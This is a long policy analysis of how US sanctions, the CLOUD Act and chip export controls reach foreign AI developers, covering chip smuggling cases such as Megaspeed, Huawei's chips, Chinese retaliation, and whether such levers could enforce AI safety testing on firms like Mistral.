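In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which is based in The Hague and had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first target was the court's British chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European officials took this as proof that Washington could switch off a public institution's computers.

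Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process leading to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". These statements are compatible if Khan lost his account while the court kept its contract. The episode shows that sanctions on one person can interrupt an American company's service inside a European institution, but it is weaker evidence of a general US power to cut off services than many accounts suggest.

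The Treasury later sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

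If the Treasury sanctioned an AI developer, American companies would have to stop renting it servers, processing its payments and distributing its apps. The president would first have to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, or rely on an existing emergency, which makes sanctions on the French developer Mistral very unlikely. But the US has sanctioned citizens of allied countries, including the International Criminal Court's British prosecutor, Karim Khan, and one of its French judges, Nicolas Guillou.

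Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That would give its customers more time, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost.

### Data stored with American cloud companies

American law can also reach the data that foreign developers store with American companies. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant could not reach them. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. An American warrant can therefore reach a developer's training data on Microsoft's servers in Paris as well as in Virginia.

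In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

The act is narrower than its reputation in Europe suggests. To obtain the contents of files, prosecutors generally need a judge to approve a warrant in a particular criminal case, and the provider can challenge the demand. The act gives American officials no right to collect Mistral's research for OpenAI's benefit.

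A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works less well for AI, because chips ordinarily have to decrypt data before they can train on it. A developer can avoid the problem by using its own data centre, as Mistral does at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Even then, the CLOUD Act may apply if the developer does enough business in the United States for an American court to claim jurisdiction over it.

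## Smuggling, substitutes and retaliation

When BIS refuses an export license, a Chinese developer may still get American chips from smugglers, and Chinese manufacturers are making more chips of their own. The Chinese government has also learned to retaliate strongly enough that Washington has suspended some of its rules.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, or 2.7 times that of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April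 2025. That would be roughly 30,000 chips.

Trade figures are limited evidence of smuggling. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors in April 2025, about 35 times as much as two years earlier, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025). But Malaysia was building data centres quickly, so most of those processors may have stayed there.

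A Chinese company's use of restricted chips does not prove that anyone smuggled them. The House Select Committee on China (2026) told the Commerce Department that DeepSeek runs on advanced Nvidia chips that cannot legally be exported to China. DeepSeek could have bought some before the ban or rented them abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and bring the models home. Renting the chips was legal at the time.

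Criminal cases are better evidence that large smuggling rings exist. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Prosecutors say the men sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and set up dummy servers for inspectors to count. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 chips. If the allegations are true, the think tank's lower figure of 10,000 looks far too low.

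### How the smuggling works

Most known schemes follow a similar pattern. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers from an established maker and declares that it will use them locally. When they arrive, it repacks them, and a freight company takes them to China under a false description. The server maker sees only the first delivery. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over Dell and Super Micro servers that had gone on to Malaysia, in transactions worth about $390 million. A Singapore minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not an American request (Fortune, 2025).

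Other smugglers ship straight from the United States. In December 2025 prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They said workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. President Trump allowed H200 sales to China a few hours after the announcement (letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Foreign governments that the US asks to stop H200 smuggling might reasonably question how dangerous the chip is.

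More cases followed in 2026. Federal agents arrested the owner of a technology reseller over an alleged $300 million server-smuggling scheme, according to a headline carried in Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

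The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also reported that export control fines had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. An increase that large is hard to believe without knowing how the departments calculated it, because Seagate's 2023 settlement alone was $300 million, and eighteen times that is $5.4 billion.

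BIS has few people to look for smugglers. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. It has fewer than 600 employees, and many of them handle licences for goods unrelated to AI. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer would have had little chance of checking the serial numbers of 100,000 chips spread across several countries.

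### The Megaspeed case

The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It started in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes the original 7Road as a state-linked Chinese gaming company, and *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces corporate links to past Chinese state investment.

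Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within about two years. It imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Thairath reported. That is almost as many chips as the middle estimate for all those smuggled into China in 2024.

In 2024, the company's assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, but its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments. Others probably financed most of the hardware, perhaps suppliers giving credit or customers paying in advance.

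Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than it seemed to need for its declared data-centre capacity. The extra chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage until buildings and electricity were available. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba, which was then legal.

The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal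 investigation.

When the New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that the company had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier.

Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than three times the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a "no sell" list works only if those companies follow it too.

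The case became a national scandal in November 2026, after press reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) noted that his departure could affect export policy, because he was close to Trump and had argued for keeping access to the Chinese market.

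On 23 November Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang. Trump, who had called for his return, cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had nothing to suggest Huang broke the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of compliance with export controls.

The same day, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The listing covers everything subject to the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion took place.

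Much of the story is still allegation:

| Matter | What the authorities have established or said | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sent to China | BIS sees a significant risk of diversion | That Megaspeed sent any chips there |
| Alice Huang's role | Singapore police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played it down | That she committed an offence over server purchases; police found insufficient evidence |
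| Espionage | Two sources told Reuters she was probably an informant, not a trained spy | Any link to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies |
| Nvidia | It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | That it knowingly helped to divert chips |

Megaspeed calls its business lawful and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore has barred her from re-entering, and its investigation of the company and six other people continues, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

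Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the case reflects badly on enforcement. BIS waited 17 months after the inspection to put the company on the Entity List. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but federal agents had already visited Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats on two House committees have asked whether someone halted the Commerce inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They have not shown that anyone acted improperly.

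The case also shows how much BIS depends on governments that do not enforce its rules. Singapore does not apply other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police could investigate false statements but not the chip diversion itself. Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and after the listing it advised data centres to cut links with blacklisted companies, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026).

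### Chinese AI chips

Smuggling matters most while Chinese companies cannot buy equally good chips at home. Huawei's Ascend series is the main domestic alternative. The table compares it with two Nvidia chips, using Huawei's September 2025 roadmap for the later models.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
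| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | about 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | about 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | about 32,000 | 14,400 |

On this schedule, Huawei will match the H200's computing power about three years after Nvidia released that chip. In late 2028, Huawei will offer only about half the computing power of a GB300. The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, possibly because Huawei could no longer rely on the dies that TSMC had made for it.

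Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 GB200s. White House officials considered the two systems comparable when they decided to allow H200 sales, according to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025).

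Comparing speed alone makes Huawei's CloudMatrix look better than it is. It is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's NVL72, but it uses more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. China can supply the electricity fairly easily, but chips are scarce, and a system that needs so many of them uses up Huawei's output quickly.

Estimates of that output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, and those of all Chinese suppliers at about 1.65 million, or 41% of the Chinese market. Kessler may have been wrong, but he was also estimating production, while IDC counted shipments. Huawei could ship processors built from the dies it had obtained from TSMC, even if SMIC made few new ones.

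Computing power is a better measure of Huawei's output than the number of chips. Chris McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2% in 2027. The share falls because he expected Huawei's production to grow but Nvidia's to grow much faster. McGuire supports strict controls, and his forecast could be far off because it depends on secret factory plans. But even if Huawei makes three times as much as he expects in 2027, it would make only 6% as much as Nvidia.

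### Limits in manufacturing and memory

To make Huawei's newer processors, SMIC needs repeated printing passes, which take time and can introduce defects. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40% for Huawei's AI chips in early 2025, meaning that SMIC made about five dies for every two that worked. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. BIS restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled millions of stacks before then. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main producer of such memory, might make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each.

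China is also trying to replace the foreign machines in its chip factories. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Officials had not published the rule but applied it when companies asked for permission to build, and they made exceptions for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese machine existed. The rule guarantees customers for toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, and seeing their machines used in real production helps them improve.

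The exceptions matter because China is furthest behind in lithography. According to another Reuters report, a Chinese team had built a prototype by early 2025 that generated extreme ultraviolet light. It had not produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Until then, Chinese factories will probably have to rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines they already own or can still buy.

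### Designing out American parts elsewhere

Companies in friendly countries have also tried to escape US export law. In the 2000s the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by American arms-export rules, so customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets without US permission. American manufacturers blamed the rules for a large loss of market share, and Congress relaxed them for commercial satellites in the 2013 defence act. But some of Thales Alenia's satellites turned out to contain controlled American components, and the company gave up the product line.

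Making an AI chip without American technology would be much harder than making a satellite without it. SiPearl, a French company, has designed a processor for European supercomputers, partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. But TSMC makes the processor, so US export law would still apply to any version powerful enough to compete with Nvidia's chips.

Makers of chipmaking machines have a more realistic chance of removing American parts. If a $50 chip brings a company's etching machine under US law, the company can redesign the circuit board. Replacing Cymer's lasers in ASML's machines would take far longer. American rules that cover trivial components therefore encourage foreign companies to remove the parts that are easiest to replace. Washington loses some leverage as a result, but those companies do not become independent.

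### Do the controls slow China or make it more independent?

Supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's experience. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. His remark is good evidence because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well American policy was working. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek later tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

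The export controls only partly explain why China cannot make the advanced chips it needs, although Members of Congress (2026) credit them for it. China was already well behind TSMC in 2022 and might have stayed behind without any controls. But the United States and the Netherlands kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC has had to use a slower and more expensive process.

The best evidence that the controls encouraged substitution comes from Chinese chip factories. An industry source told Reuters that before the controls, these factories mostly preferred American tools and gave local suppliers little chance to prove themselves. Losing reliable access to American tools gave them a strong commercial reason to switch. Huawei also gained customers that would probably have stayed with Nvidia, and software engineers now have more reason to write for Huawei's chips.

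Critics sometimes overstate how much the export controls pushed China to make its own chips. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published ambitious targets for domestic production the following year, long before the 2022 controls, so some substitution would have happened anyway. A steady supply of Nvidia chips probably would not have made Beijing abandon the effort either, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, after Washington had allowed sales to resume.

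A November 2026 Senate letter cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's, according to EconoTimes. Supporters of the export controls can argue that the gap would be smaller without them, and critics that four years of controls should have produced a larger one. The size of the gap doesn't show who is right, because Chinese developers also had smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models.

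The two claims are compatible. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, who need large numbers of good chips now, while helping Chinese toolmakers, whose work will produce results over a decade or more. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how much a lead in AI matters in the next few years. Someone who expects AI to become decisive by 2030 should accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035, but anyone expecting slower change has good reason to worry about losing the market and the leverage that comes with it.

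### Rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in strong magnets, lasers and other products. It refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. Cars contain dozens of these magnets, and chipmaking machines need them to position wafers precisely.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. Washington soon lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in return for easier access to rare earths.

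In September BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to many subsidiaries. China replied on 9 October with rules that borrowed heavily from American law. From 1 December, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets and some other goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ordinary American de minimis limit is 25%. Another provision, much like the foreign direct product rule, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. China also announced case-by-case review of exports of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

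Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. He and President Xi Jinping reached a truce on 30 October. Within two weeks, China had suspended the October rules and BIS had suspended the affiliates rule, each for about a year. The two governments have since extended parts of the truce into January 2027.

China's retaliation has been effective against new American measures, but it has not removed the main controls on advanced chips. It also did not stop BIS from issuing the remote access rule in November 2026, ten days after the truce was extended. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion".

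Like the United States, China weakens its leverage by using it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries take years to build, so China will keep most of its advantage for some time. A magnet shortage can stop a car plant within weeks, while an AI developer that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones. China may therefore have more leverage in a short confrontation.

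### Nexperia

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia was caught between the two governments in the autumn of 2025. It makes tens of billions of simple chips a year, many of which cost a few cents and go into cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024.

In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption from the planned affiliates rule. BIS issued the rule on 29 September, which put Nexperia under the same restrictions as its parent.

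The Dutch economy minister took powers over Nexperia the next day under a 1952 law that no government had used before. The order let him block decisions that might move the company's technology or production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and removed Wingtech's control over its shares in Nexperia.

On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished chips. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its output to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its sales. Later that month the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory, saying the factory had not paid for them.

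Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that it had lost about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, because of the shortage. It could not quickly switch suppliers, because carmakers test even a cheap chip for months before using it.

The truce eased the crisis. China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the company stayed divided, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of its management and kept Zhang out of his job.

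The affiliates rule, which was meant to prevent evasion, contributed to the shortage that stopped Honda's plant and hurt American car factories, but it was not the only cause. The Dutch minister said he had acted because of serious mismanagement and the risk that Nexperia would move essential technology to China, not because of American pressure. He had worried about the company before September. But American officials had asked for a new chief executive, and his order came a day after the rule, so American pressure probably influenced at least the timing.

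### Two laws at once

Chinese law now punishes some of the conduct that American law requires. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets victims sue. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added supply-chain security regulations that let officials investigate foreign companies if they damage China's supply chains by breaking off normal dealings with Chinese partners or treating them unfairly. The penalties can include bans on trading with China or investing there.

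Without a licence from BIS, the Malaysian operator discussed earlier must cut back its large Chinese tenant by February or risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips. If it complies, Chinese officials could decide that it has broken off a normal business relationship because of a foreign government's discriminatory rule. A licence would solve the problem, but the operator cannot count on getting one.

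American due diligence requirements add to the difficulty, because checking who owns a Chinese customer may mean asking questions in China. The April regulations restrict gathering supply chain information there in ways that breach Chinese law, so an investigator who meets BIS's requirements could get into trouble with the Chinese authorities.

China has already punished companies in similar disputes. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its "unreliable entity" list, accusing it of discriminating against Chinese products. PVH had stopped using cotton from Xinjiang, and the United States bars imports from the region because it presumes they are made with forced labour. In October 2025 China added TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's chip inside a Huawei processor, to the same list.

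Companies usually try to avoid an open conflict. They may let a contract expire, raise the price or cite a shortage without mentioning US law. Chinese officials have also left many companies alone, since punishing every foreign firm that obeys BIS would drive away investment China wants. The operator in Malaysia would probably choose to keep its chips, because it cannot run a data centre without them. The choice would be much harder for Volkswagen or Samsung, which have factories in China that they cannot move.

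## Whether these levers could carry AI safety rules abroad

The United States has used its leverage mostly to keep computing power away from China, but it might also use that leverage to make AI development safer in other countries. Frontier AI developers outside China need American chips, and they usually want American money or customers too. If Washington allowed access to these only for developers that followed an American safety rule, the rule would in practice bind companies in Paris and Toronto, even if France and Canada never adopted it.

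### The argument from dependence

O'Keefe (2024) makes a version of this argument in *Chips for Peace*. He observes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and proposes that they form a club with three commitments. Each member would regulate its own frontier developers, under standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, for example through subsidised access to models. All members would deny non-member states advanced chips, and perhaps cloud computing and dangerous model weights.

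An international organisation would publish the standards, and members would write them into national law. Inspectors from the organisation and other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips. O'Keefe compares the role of chips in this scheme to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, France would help write the standards and would itself apply them to Mistral. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. In a related 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, states would withhold AI inputs from countries whose regulation an international body had not certified. Both proposals assume that control over access to chips is enough to enforce safety rules, but neither gives the United States sole authority to set them.

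O'Keefe acknowledges the scheme's weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so withholding them does more collateral damage. In 2024 nobody knew whether governments could monitor compliance at an acceptable cost. The scheme also depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith, and he expects some to be lenient towards national champions, as France might well be tempted to be with Mistral.

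The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued after the AI Diffusion Rule that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a range of possible policies, with a "strategy of control" at one end that confines the best AI to a small club of American allies. It adds that someone can support controls on chips while opposing controls on software. That position would be harder to hold if chip controls were used to enforce a safety rule, because the government would be using its control of hardware to decide what software people may release.

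### Conditions attached to chips so far

In October 2024 BIS created a validated end-user programme for data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, apart from those in group D:5. Approved operators could import chips without applying for a licence each time. According to the Federal Register (2024), applicants had to list their current and potential customers, disclose any dealings with blacklisted organisations, and explain how they would protect their buildings and networks. They also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. BIS could cap the computing power an operator provided to countries of concern.

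The host government had to give Washington assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It dealt with this danger by controlling who could use the chips, but the programme did not require anyone to test a model for those abilities.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to regulating AI development, because some of its conditions depended on the size of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security required certain buyers in top-tier countries to promise not to rent out their chips without permission to companies from outside those countries for training a closed model with more than 10^26 operations. Cloud companies were to treat such a request as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export the model. Anyone who received covered weights under the rule's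 main exception had to store them in a secure facility.

These conditions show that BIS can write chip rules that target large training runs. But the conditions were based on the developer's nationality and the security of the weights. A French company could have trained a dangerous model on its chips without testing the model, while a Brazilian company needed permission to rent the same chips even to train a harmless one.

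The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China covers the chip, not the models trained on it. The rule's customer screening is meant to keep out prohibited users.

The US government has used export controls in response to a model's behaviour only once, in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the company promised better safeguards. That order restricted foreigners' access to an American developer's models, not a foreign developer's access to chips.

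### Chips that report their location

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

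The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. That rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, but not Johor. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could use it to reply from a computer in Johor after the chip had gone.

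Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the bill's inspections would be "periodic", so an operator could prepare for them. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that her concern is reasonable.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, so his account is far from conclusive. Still, the physics of tracking is simple, and the main difficulty is probably protecting the key.

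The bill is close to becoming law. It is in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

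A chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. A chip in Johor could report its location accurately while training a model no one had tested. O'Keefe mentions hardware that would block certain risky uses, but he calls the idea speculative.

### A French developer refuses a safety test

Suppose the United States required a government-approved safety test before anyone released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Mistral refused.

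Mistral already has enough chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel to train such a model. A GB300 performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so at 40% of peak speed the site's 13,800 chips would manage:

13,800 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about six weeks, so Mistral could finish the model before a cut in its chip supply made much difference.

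BIS could cut off that supply within days in any of three ways. The worldwide foreign direct product rule already gives it jurisdiction over new Nvidia chips sent to France. It could send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to Mistral, as it did for the H20, or put Mistral on the Entity List. It could also add France to the list of countries to which chip exports need a licence, but that would punish every French buyer, and BIS created the list to prevent diversion.

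The chips Mistral already owns are a harder problem for Washington. BIS could require a licence to train an untested model on American chips, modelling the rule on its end-use control for data centres that serve Chinese companies. But that kind of control applies when an operator puts its chips to a new use, and Mistral could reply that it bought its chips to train large models and was still doing so. Even if BIS won that argument, it could only fine Mistral or restrict its future purchases, because American officials have no way to switch off a data centre near Paris.

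Nvidia could stop providing spare parts and software updates. Mistral could take parts from broken servers and keep using the software it had, probably for a few years, but by then its competitors would be using much better chips.

The threat to Mistral's growth is more serious, because the company would need American permission for the chips in nearly all the capacity it plans to add by 2030. Designing its own chip would not help, because TSMC would have to apply the same American rules.

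The other levers are weaker or harder to use:

- **Rented computing power.** An American cloud company could cut Mistral off within minutes. BIS has no clear authority to order this, since the November 2026 rule covers only Chinese customers and the Remote Access Security Act has not passed. Mistral could move its most important work to its own sites.
- **American customers.** Congress could bar untested models from the American market. Such a law would be the easiest to defend abroad, because it would regulate sales inside the United States. But Mistral could survive without its American customers, or withhold the new model from them and keep selling its smaller ones.
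- **Investment.** Washington would need a new law or an emergency order to stop Americans from investing in Mistral, and the company would keep the money it has already raised.
- **Sanctions.** An emergency order forbidding Americans to deal with Mistral would stop chips, cloud services and many payments within days. It would also be an extraordinary step against an ally's leading AI company in a dispute over testing.

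Mistral would probably accept the test if it were cheap and quick, because a few weeks' delay would hurt it much less than losing the next generation of chips. It would have more reason to resist if the test meant handing over its weights or letting American officials block a release. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, so the dispute might be mostly about whose test counts.

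Washington would also have to make the threat before Mistral published the model's weights. After that, anyone could copy them, and cutting off Mistral's chips would punish the company without taking the model out of circulation.

### A Chinese developer with its own chips

Suppose the developer is Chinese, trains on Huawei processors and releases its models as open weights. A hundred of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems contain 38,400 processors, less than 5% of the AI chips that IDC estimated Huawei shipped in 2025. At 40% of their combined peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. DeepSeek's trouble with training on Huawei chips suggests it would take longer in practice, but the developer could still reach the rule's threshold.

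The developer has little to lose by refusing the test, since it already has limited access to American chips and investors and may earn nothing from American users. Washington could forbid American companies to use an untested model. This would protect some American users, but the developer could still release the model to everyone else.

Washington could instead offer an incentive, such as licences for H200 chips if the developer accepted testing. That might appeal to a company short of computing power. But Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips and would probably not let American officials examine a leading Chinese model.

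An American test requirement would therefore work best on developers in friendly countries and worst on the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. This is a serious defect if the goal is to prevent a global catastrophe, because one dangerous open-weight model can spread everywhere. It matters less if most of the danger comes from the few companies with the largest computing clusters, since hardly anyone can build those without American chips.

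### Does the law allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act is about national security and foreign policy and contains no general mandate to regulate AI safety. A critic could argue that BIS would be using the power Congress gave it over chips to regulate research in France.

The statute is broad, however. The January 2026 rule cites a provision that authorises any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. A test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons fits a national security statute fairly well, particularly since BIS cited that danger as a reason for its 2024 programme, but a test for political bias or bad medical advice would fit poorly. Mistral would have trouble challenging either test in court, because judicial review of export controls is limited.

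### Would Washington follow its own rule?

A foreign government could fairly ask why its companies should pass an American test if American companies don't have to. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said the transparency commitments of American AI companies were "ultimately only voluntary". Binding rules that applied only to foreign companies would look like protectionism.

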